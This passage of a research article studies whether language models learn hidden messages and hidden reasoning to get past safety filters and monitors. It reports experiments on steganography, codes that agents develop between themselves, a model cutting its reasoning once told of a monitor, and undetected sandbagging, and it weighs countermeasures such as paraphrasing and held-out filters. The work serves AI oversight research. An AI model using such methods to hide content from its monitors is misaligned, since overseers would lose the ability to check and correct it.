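| Reasoning in an open code | Nearly perfect almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Hiding known values | Nearly perfect within about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
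| Hidden reasoning | 69% at step 760 | 54% to 59% from step 100 to step 280 |

At 64 attempts per step, the model learned to hide known values in about 6,400 attempts, but still couldn't reason in hidden form after more than 48,000.

The model recorded the first result correctly but was close to guessing from the third one on, so the 69% average overstates how much of the skill it learned. A model that got two of the five results right and guessed the rest would average 70%. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the first few results internally and then wrote them down, which is only messaging. It never learned to read a hidden result back and continue from it.

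Their explanation, a hypothesis they did not test directly, is that hidden reasoning requires too much at once. A language model runs one pass of computation for each token. To reason in an open code, it has to recover the previous result, update it and write the new one in that pass. To hide a message, it has to record a given value while also producing sensible prose. Hidden reasoning requires all of this in the same pass.

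The monitor could also explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the same gap appeared when the team trained models by imitation, without a monitor. The hidden-reasoning run began with an average suspicion score of 6.2. At that level, even perfect hiding receives 0.58 points, slightly less than ordinary text with guesses. The reward therefore favoured looking harmless before getting the values right, and the suspicion score did fall to 1 early in training. The messaging run used the same formula but began at 2.6, where accuracy already brought a high reward.

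The quick success with open codes is also limited, because the code in these runs needed only two symbols and the task was very simple. Karpov cites a study of 28 ciphers and ten models, which found that the models could reason accurately only in trivial ciphers. Karpov also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning failed to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in cipher.

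### When the training data contain the answer

A model can fail to learn a task through reinforcement learning because the task is too hard for it, or because it never happens to find a solution that training could reinforce. To separate these explanations, Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models, ranging from 30 billion to 975 billion parameters, on texts in which a program had already hidden messages correctly.

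They used two side tasks. The first was a running total that restarts from zero whenever it reaches three. As with the coin, a model might track this without using its written notes. The second was a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges the cups. The order of the moves matters, and computer scientists believe that a network of fixed size can follow a long game only by writing down positions along the way.

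The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to hide 95% of the values correctly. A dash means the team didn't run the test.

| Model | Total: known values | Total: hidden reasoning | Shell game: known values | Shell game: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
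| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | – | – |

Models learned hidden reasoning in six of the eleven combinations, taking 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they took to learn messaging. All the models learned the open code within 200 steps. Size did not guarantee success, since Inkling, the largest model, was still near chance when its run ended, though that run was short.

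These results show that several models can do hidden reasoning, so part of the difficulty in reinforcement learning must be discovering how to do it. They also make it risky to conclude much from a plateau in training. On the running-total task, Qwen3.6 got no full sequence of nine values right in its first 4,300 steps. It was still below 10% at about step 9,500, but rose above 90% some 900 steps later. Requiring all nine values to be right exaggerates the jump, because a model that gets each value right 80% of the time, independently, gets all nine right only 13% of the time. Even so, a developer who checked at step 9,000 would have seen almost no success and had little warning of the rise.

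*StegoBench*, a set of 18 known schemes for hiding information in text, suggests that models can learn a scheme through fine-tuning when the hiding depends on local choices of individual tokens. Such schemes require little coordination over longer stretches of text.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

Hidden reasoning came easily on one kind of ordinary question. The model had to fill a bag with items of different weights and values by trying several random selections and keeping the best. The task doesn't determine which selections to try, so the model can hide a value in a choice that looks arbitrary without making the answer worse.

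With this task, Qwen3.6 went from guessing to 100% accuracy in about twenty steps of reinforcement learning, and its average suspicion score fell to 1.2. Without any training, GPT-5.5 used a description of the scheme and eight examples to track a bit through 24 changes. It gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models in that test lost track of the bit, most of them within the first few changes.

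Schulz and colleagues think the task works so well because it separates the two jobs. When the model records a hidden value, it has nothing else to decide, so the problem becomes about as easy as reasoning in an open code.

To check whether the models relied on their hidden notes, the team changed one recorded value and let the model continue, much as the coin researchers had inserted a letter. In the two reinforcement learning runs that succeeded on this task, 84% and 71% of the later values were consistent with the inserted mistake. The fine-tuned Qwen3.6 model, by contrast, mostly ignored a mistake in one of the first four positions and mostly followed a later one. It could apparently redo three or four steps internally and needed the text for anything longer.

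When Qwen3.6 learned this task by reinforcement learning, the reward was based on checking every hidden value, which no ordinary training run would do. The team therefore repeated the experiment and rewarded only a correct final answer, with the same reduction for suspicion. Over 40 steps, the 35-billion-parameter model averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30, after about 1,900 attempts. Its hidden intermediate values also became fully accurate, although they were not rewarded.

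This is the strongest evidence so far that a reward for results alone can produce hidden reasoning. It is less alarming because the prompt still described the scheme and told the model to use it. The larger model also had some of the ability before training. With prompting alone, its hidden values stayed better than chance for roughly the first twelve changes, and the training task had nine. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened something the larger model already did fairly often, whereas the smaller model rarely produced anything worth reinforcing.

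The hiding wasn't very good either. The suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was still around 4 when training stopped, but the team counted a text as covert only if it scored 3 or below. In these runs, suspicion could reduce the accuracy reward by at most half, so a correct answer with a score of 5.2 still received about 77% of it. A harsher penalty might have led to better hiding, or to no hiding at all. The team reports only one run of each model, which isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to size.

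### Who decodes the message?

Training can reward a model for using a code only if something can decode it. For the supplied schemes, Schulz and colleagues used a program built to decode them. When the model designed its own scheme, a fresh copy of the model decoded the messages using the original's written description of the scheme. An ordinary grader has neither such a program nor such a description.

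The earlier condition for hiding the digit to pay, $b > c$, assumed that the grader always recovers it. If the grader succeeds only a fraction $q$ of the time, the condition becomes

$$qb > c.$$

Encoding lowered the score by 2 points and a decoded digit raised it by 5, so the grader would have to decode at least 40% of the stories to make up for the lost points.

$q$ depends heavily on the reader. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models hide phrases of up to four words in answers to everyday requests, then gave each model the same 158 texts and the rule for decoding them. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had written 153 of the texts, recovered 157 phrases. GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. With the numbers in the story, using this code would gain points if Gemini did the grading and lose points if either of the others did.

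The weaker readers mainly had trouble finding the symbols in the text. On a smaller set of 72 texts, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed every message when the researchers extracted the symbols for it, but only 29 when it had to extract them itself. A grader could therefore give no credit for a message it was able to understand, because it had failed to extract the symbols.

Tailor and colleagues also found that their models did not always hide phrases in the way the instructions implied. In 706 of 7,200 answers, 675 of them written by Gemini, a program could reconstruct the phrase from patterns that the instructions had not specified. This is modest evidence that a capable model can fill in the details of an incomplete scheme, and that another copy of the model can often follow.

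Some decoders could also recover hidden phrases despite errors. Under two of the rules, the decoder recovered the phrase from 294 texts in which the writer had not followed the rule exactly. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, apparently because the original made more sense. In training, a decoder that tolerates errors would make codes easier to learn, because even flawed early attempts would receive some reward.

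Passing hidden messages is harder for two models that have never communicated. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that separate agents often choose the same general kind of scheme but rarely agree on all the details.

Repeated contact can make up for this. Dineen and colleagues had one agent send another a series of short updates about a simulated security incident. Only the sender knew which of four connections was malicious, and it had instructions to keep this confidential. The receiver chose a connection to block, and both then learned whether the choice was right. Nobody gave the agents a code, and the models' weights never changed.

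In ten games between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the receiver's accuracy rose from chance (25%) to 98.8% after 60 rounds. When the receiver saw the same final updates without the history of earlier rounds, it was right 26.2% of the time, so the code depended entirely on what the two agents had learned about each other's wording.

The monitor in this experiment judged each update separately, seeing the public report but none of the earlier rounds. It was therefore a segment filter on the conversation, and it approved every final update in the Sol games. But each update conveyed the answer by itself to a reader who had learned how to interpret it, so the harm wasn't spread across several updates. A filter that saw earlier rounds would at least have had the information needed to learn how to interpret the updates too.

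Among the other senders, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in all ten games and Claude Opus 5 in three. GPT-5.6 Luna got most of its messages past the monitor but conveyed nothing. The monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final updates.

The agents also shared some associations from the start. When Dineen and colleagues separately asked copies of Sol to match four values with four descriptions of the weather, the copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. A code can begin from shared associations like these, which resemble the connotations that o1 used, without anyone choosing it. They also make a code easier for an outsider to guess.

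The agents learned in conversation, not through changes to their weights, so the habit would not carry over to a new partner. Each message also carried only two bits, enough to pick one of four possibilities. But the experiment shows that we can't count on models needing someone to provide the scheme.

Even a model that can develop a code may first learn a simpler way to evade a monitor. In a 2026 experiment designed to reward codes, models left their forbidden reasoning in plain language and learned to phrase it so that the monitor misjudged it. Critics replied that a stronger monitor might still push models towards a code because it would be harder to mislead.

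### Which ability does spreading content require?

A model that knows the secret digit before it begins the story has nothing to work out, so conveying the digit resembles sending a hidden message. With the three clues, it doesn't need a code. It only has to choose suitable facts, and it can reread the clues it has already given. None of the experiments trained a model to do this, but the parts of the task look much more like hiding messages, which models learned in a hundred steps, than like hidden reasoning, where progress stalled.

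Splitting the digit into random shares takes a little computation, because the last share depends on all the others. With three shares, a model can probably do the two steps of arithmetic internally, since the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 could redo three or four steps. With twenty shares, the last one depends on the sum of the other nineteen. A model that couldn't add them internally would have to keep a running total in its text, in a form that also passed the filter.

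Sometimes the model has to work out the forbidden content itself, as in a long calculation whose result it must not reveal. If the filter reads only the final answer, the model can do the calculation in its chain of thought and then hide the result. If the filter also reads the chain of thought, the model has to get every intermediate result past it.

But getting past a segment filter doesn't necessarily require hidden reasoning. Schulz and colleagues used a monitor that judged whole answers. Against a segment filter, an open code like the coin letters might be enough, and open codes were the quickest to learn. A filter that checks only for forbidden subjects might ignore a row of unexplained symbols, but one that also flags text with no apparent purpose probably would not. When the team put random words before ordinary answers, GPT-5-mini gave them an average suspicion score of 9.9.

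Message length is a further obstacle. The longest hidden message in the work by Schulz and colleagues was 24 bits, equivalent to three characters of uncompressed text and far less than ordinary prose could carry in theory. Tailor and colleagues used phrases of up to 20 characters, and two of their three models recovered fewer than 60% of the phrases from texts the models themselves had written. A page of instructions is hundreds of times longer than such a phrase. For content of that size, training seems more likely to produce dilution in plain language than any of these codes, because dilution needs no encoding scheme.

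Agents that write software may be an exception. Schulz and colleagues point out that these agents make many arbitrary choices, such as what to name variables, and such choices made hidden reasoning easy in the packing task. An agent can also read what it wrote earlier, and a filter that checks each file separately may never receive a name and its later use together.

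## Which countermeasures close the gap, and at what cost?

Giving the filter both files together would solve that problem, but it would have to process more text. A developer can also leave the filter unchanged and either keep its verdicts out of training, so that the model isn't rewarded for evasion, or change wording that could contain a hidden code.

### Keeping the filter out of the reward

If a filter's verdicts never affect training, they can't train the model to evade it. But the developer gives up the benefit of penalizing flagged outputs, which can be considerable at first. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, solved more tasks honestly when the monitor was part of its reward.

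If flags drop after a developer trains a model against a filter, the model may have stopped writing forbidden content, or it may have learned to write forbidden content that the filter misses. The filter's count is the same either way, so it is no longer an independent check. Checking the answers with a second filter that wasn't used in training can often show which happened. In the invented figures below, a developer has trained a model against filter A, which reads segments, until A flags only 10 answers in 1,000. The developer then runs filter B on the same answers.

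| What the model learned | Flags from A | Flags from B, if B reads segments | Flags from B, if B reads whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To leave the content out | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| To use phrases that A misjudges | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| To spread the content over segments | 10 | 10 | 300 |

Filter B can catch phrases that filter A misjudges only if it makes different mistakes, so it needs different training examples and preferably a different design. It also has to read whole answers to detect content spread across chunks. Low counts from both filters suggest that the model is leaving out the forbidden content, but they don't prove it, because a code that neither filter recognises would produce the same counts.

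B can lose its independence too. If developers run ten versions of a training process and keep the one that B flags least, they are selecting for whatever B misses, though far more weakly than reinforcement learning would. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* similarly warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers notice may leave them with a model whose reward hacking is harder to notice.

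### Commitments and accidents

Developers' public statements about this mostly concern chains of thought. In March 2025 OpenAI urged extreme caution about even light supervision of a model's reasoning, because it is hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intentions. Unsupervised reasoning may contain text that a company can't show to users, so OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise it or clean it up. Outsiders then depend on the summaries. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

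OpenAI's 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* refers to the company's ongoing commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Its alignment blog states a looser aim, to avoid "strong" direct pressure. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning of Astra, which it released in September 2026. It has reason to hedge, because it had accidentally graded the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and other models.

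Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research reports that a technical error during the training of Claude Mythos Preview exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made it a clear priority to avoid such training. Redwood Research adds that preventing these errors was not a top priority because Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable reasoning in its risk assessments.

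A developer can check for such errors with little work. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward program receives. The chance of seeing at least one error is 99.98% if 8% of samples contain reasoning that shouldn't be there, but only about 1% if 0.01% do. An automated test can cover far more samples by changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. To test a segment filter the same way, the developer could insert a sentence that the filter always flags into the reasoning and check that the reward stays the same. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of weeks.

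These commitments don't cover answers. OpenAI deliberately included a safety score for the final answer in GPT-5's reward, and it would be hard to teach a model what to leave out without some such grading. Keeping one filter out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that a model won't pick up evasive habits. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit a habit that an earlier one learned under training pressure.

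### Rewriting the text

A paraphraser is a program that rewords an answer before anyone reads it. If the length of the story's first word encodes the secret digit, rewording the story will usually change that word, and the reader will decode the wrong digit.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information survives rewriting. In each trial, a program hid a random message in an answer, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer, and a decoder that knew the scheme tried to recover the message. They built the hiding schemes themselves, with access to models as strong as GPT-4, because they expected such schemes to be at least as good as any a language model of the time could learn. One scheme, for example, chose among 16 opening sentences, and another asked the model to work a 30-bit message into its answer, which usually produced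 made-up acronyms or names.

After paraphrasing, less than 2 bits of hidden information per answer survived in nearly every case. Roger and Greenblatt give this as about 3 bits per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 words). At that rate, a 500-bit message would need some 28,000 words, while the 3.32-bit secret digit would need fewer than 200. Much like the KL penalty, paraphrasing therefore makes it hard to hide a paragraph but does little to stop a hidden digit.

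The figure is also an average, estimated from how often the complete message survived. If a 30-bit message gets through intact in one answer out of fifteen, the formula gives only about 1.6 bits per answer. An operator might care more about the one answer that carried the whole message than about the average.

Rewriting lowered the quality of answers to open-ended requests by 8%, as judged by GPT-4, but did little harm to explanations of maths problems. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 rewrite GPT-4's answers added 5% to the price and 50% to the delay. The loss of quality could grow as models improve. The paraphraser has to be weak, because a strong one might understand the code and reproduce it in the new version. If the strongest model that can't use such codes is far weaker than the model whose answers it rewrites, it may not be able to preserve a good answer.

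### What a faithful paraphrase keeps

Paraphrasing destroys codes in wording because it changes the words and keeps the meaning. Diluted content survives because it is part of the meaning. If a story says that the digit is odd, a good paraphraser may write that it can't be divided evenly by two, and a reader with the other two clues will still get 7. Random shares written into the story as plain numbers would also survive, since changing a number changes a fact, but shares hidden in the choice of words probably would not.

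Roger and Greenblatt also tested a paraphraser that reads the user's question and keeps only what is relevant to it. This paraphraser might remove stray numbers from a story, but it would probably keep clues that matter to the plot.

Some codes survive paraphrasing because they depend on choices of content rather than wording. If a model illustrates an idea with an example, a weak paraphraser may not find another that works as well. In a computer program, the order of two commands may be arbitrary or essential, and the paraphraser has to understand the program to know which. Coding agents make many such choices, and arbitrary choices made hidden reasoning easy to learn in the bag-packing task. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, such as an obscure example where a standard one exists. However, if developers use that penalty in training, they add another filter to the reward.

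Later evidence is less encouraging than the 2023 figure. Mathew and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing didn't fully stop models that had learned to pass each other hidden information. Hints that rely on connotation should be especially hard to remove by paraphrasing, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the tone.

Paraphrasing might be more useful during training than afterwards. If the grader reads only paraphrased stories, it can decode the digit only by luck, one time in ten. A correct digit adds 5 points, so encoding adds 0.5 points on average but still loses 2 points of quality, which lowers the total score. Dilution would still raise the score, because the grader can follow the clues in the paraphrased version. Roger and Greenblatt didn't train any models this way, so this calculation is untested.

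### Checking the sampling

Another way to restrict the channel is to verify that each token is one the model would have chosen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents such a check for a different threat, in which someone takes over the computer that runs a model and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers.

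A language model's random choices usually come from a number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same tokens. The operator therefore logs every answer with its seed, and a separate, trusted computer recalculates a random sample of them. Some tokens may differ because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work. In the team's experiments, rounding left more than one possible choice for only about 2% of tokens.

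A sender who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in those few tokens. If each allows two choices, the sender can hide about 0.02 bits per token, compared with 0.67 for the best method on Llama 3 without verification. In a 607-token answer, that is about 12 bits, down from about 410.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5%. A theft that would have taken about a day would then take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions, a large difference for a service with heavy traffic. The check needs little computation because a model can process a finished text in one pass, which uses its hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing token by token. The operator also has to check only a sample of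 answers, as long as nobody can predict which ones.

However, the check can't catch a code the model learned in training. For example, a model might learn to begin its story with "cold" when the secret digit is odd and "bright" when it is even. The trusted computer runs the same model on the same prompt, which contains the same digit, so it also predicts "cold" and every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme offers no defence when leaking is the model's intended behaviour. The check would catch methods such as Pang and Bai's, which replace the random draw and leave the model unchanged.

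### Letting the filter read more

The most direct way to counter spreading is to have the filter read more text. The table compares several ways of checking a 6,400-token answer whose three clues are 300 tokens apart, assuming the filter runs every 200 tokens unless it waits for the end.

| Method | Tokens read | Verdicts | Longest wait for a check | All three clues in one input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
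| Separate segments | 6,400 | 32 | 200 tokens | No |
| Windows with 50 earlier tokens | 7,950 | 32 | 200 tokens | No |
| Windows with 700 earlier tokens | 27,200 | 32 | 200 tokens | Yes |
| All text so far | 105,600 | 32 | 200 tokens | Yes |
| Whole answer, once | 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 tokens | Yes |
| Running total of segment scores | 6,400 | 32 | 200 tokens | No |

Larger overlaps work only up to a distance the operator fixes in advance, and a model that learned that distance could put the clues further apart. Rereading everything has no such limit, but in this example it takes about sixteen times as much reading as a single review. A classifier that carries its internal state forward avoids most of the extra reading, and Anthropic's cascade has shown that a filter with access to the whole exchange can run on little compute.

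More verdicts produce more false alarms, which favours a single review. The increase is smaller for overlapping windows than for separate segments, because overlapping windows share much of their text, so the filter's mistakes on them tend to coincide.

A running total requires almost no extra computation and can catch weak evidence as it builds up, if the operator accepts that a strict limit on false alarms makes real ones come later. It does little against the three clues and nothing against random shares. The operator also has to decide how to combine the scores. Rinberg and colleagues faced the same choice with their token scores and concluded that no rule is right for every attack, since a defender doesn't know how an attacker will distribute the material. For example, a sum that restarts with each conversation will miss evidence spread over many conversations.

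No user is waiting for the answer during training, so a developer who wants a filter in the reward can run it on each whole finished answer. This removes the incentive to spread forbidden content across segments but keeps the incentive to leave it out. The model might still learn to exploit the filter's mistakes or to use a code, so the developer would also need a held-out filter.

### When a wider view is not enough

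OpenAI compared monitors that could see different parts of Astra's work. In one test, the researchers told Astra to attack a decoy computer service. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and sometimes none, though nobody had asked it to evade the monitor. The monitor then caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

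Seeing more text didn't help when the researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose. A deliberate wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks like an honest mistake, and OpenAI's monitoring system caught almost none of them, even with access to everything Astra wrote. On coding tasks, it caught 2.1% when Astra was told to avoid detection. Forbidden content is easier to find because the text has to convey it to somebody. A filter that reads the whole text at least has the clues, unless the content is in a code the filter can't decode.

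OpenAI applies this kind of monitoring to all of Astra's work with outside software tools and describes the computing cost as significant.

### How well models control their reasoning

Developers can also test whether a model is becoming more capable of evasion. CoT-Control is a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The score is the share of cases where the reasoning follows the instruction. OpenAI published results for 13 models in early 2026, with scores from 0.1% to 15.4%. The reasoning often mentioned that it was breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

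At that time, training seemed to make control worse. One open 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

Astra was an exception to this pattern. OpenAI found that it followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In UK AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, and it described sunlight on a wooden desk before giving the right answer. Its control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. Astra also got better at solving problems without written reasoning as its control increased, which would make it easier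 to write about something else.

These scores matter for learned evasion because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. The small models in the coin experiment had great trouble replacing a banned letter. A model that can already avoid a word on request and still solve the problem is more likely to produce such a substitution by chance in training. A rising score is therefore an early warning, though it doesn't show that the model would avoid words without being asked.

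A low score is less reassuring for filters that read the model's output, as most segment filters do. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper that introduced CoT-Control, finds that models follow such instructions much less reliably in their reasoning than in their output. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, complied only 5% of the time with instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" when reasoning about genetics.

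The test doesn't measure hidden reasoning either. To test that, OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and a separate maths problem that it normally needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide the numerical answer in its code. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that read everything and was looking for unrelated maths detected the work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning in innocent text. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, argues that this claim is unjustified. The test relied on instructions, and Astra hadn't been trained in any hiding scheme. Some of the models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned learned hidden reasoning only after thousands of steps, so Astra's failure when instructed is weak evidence about what a model could learn through training.
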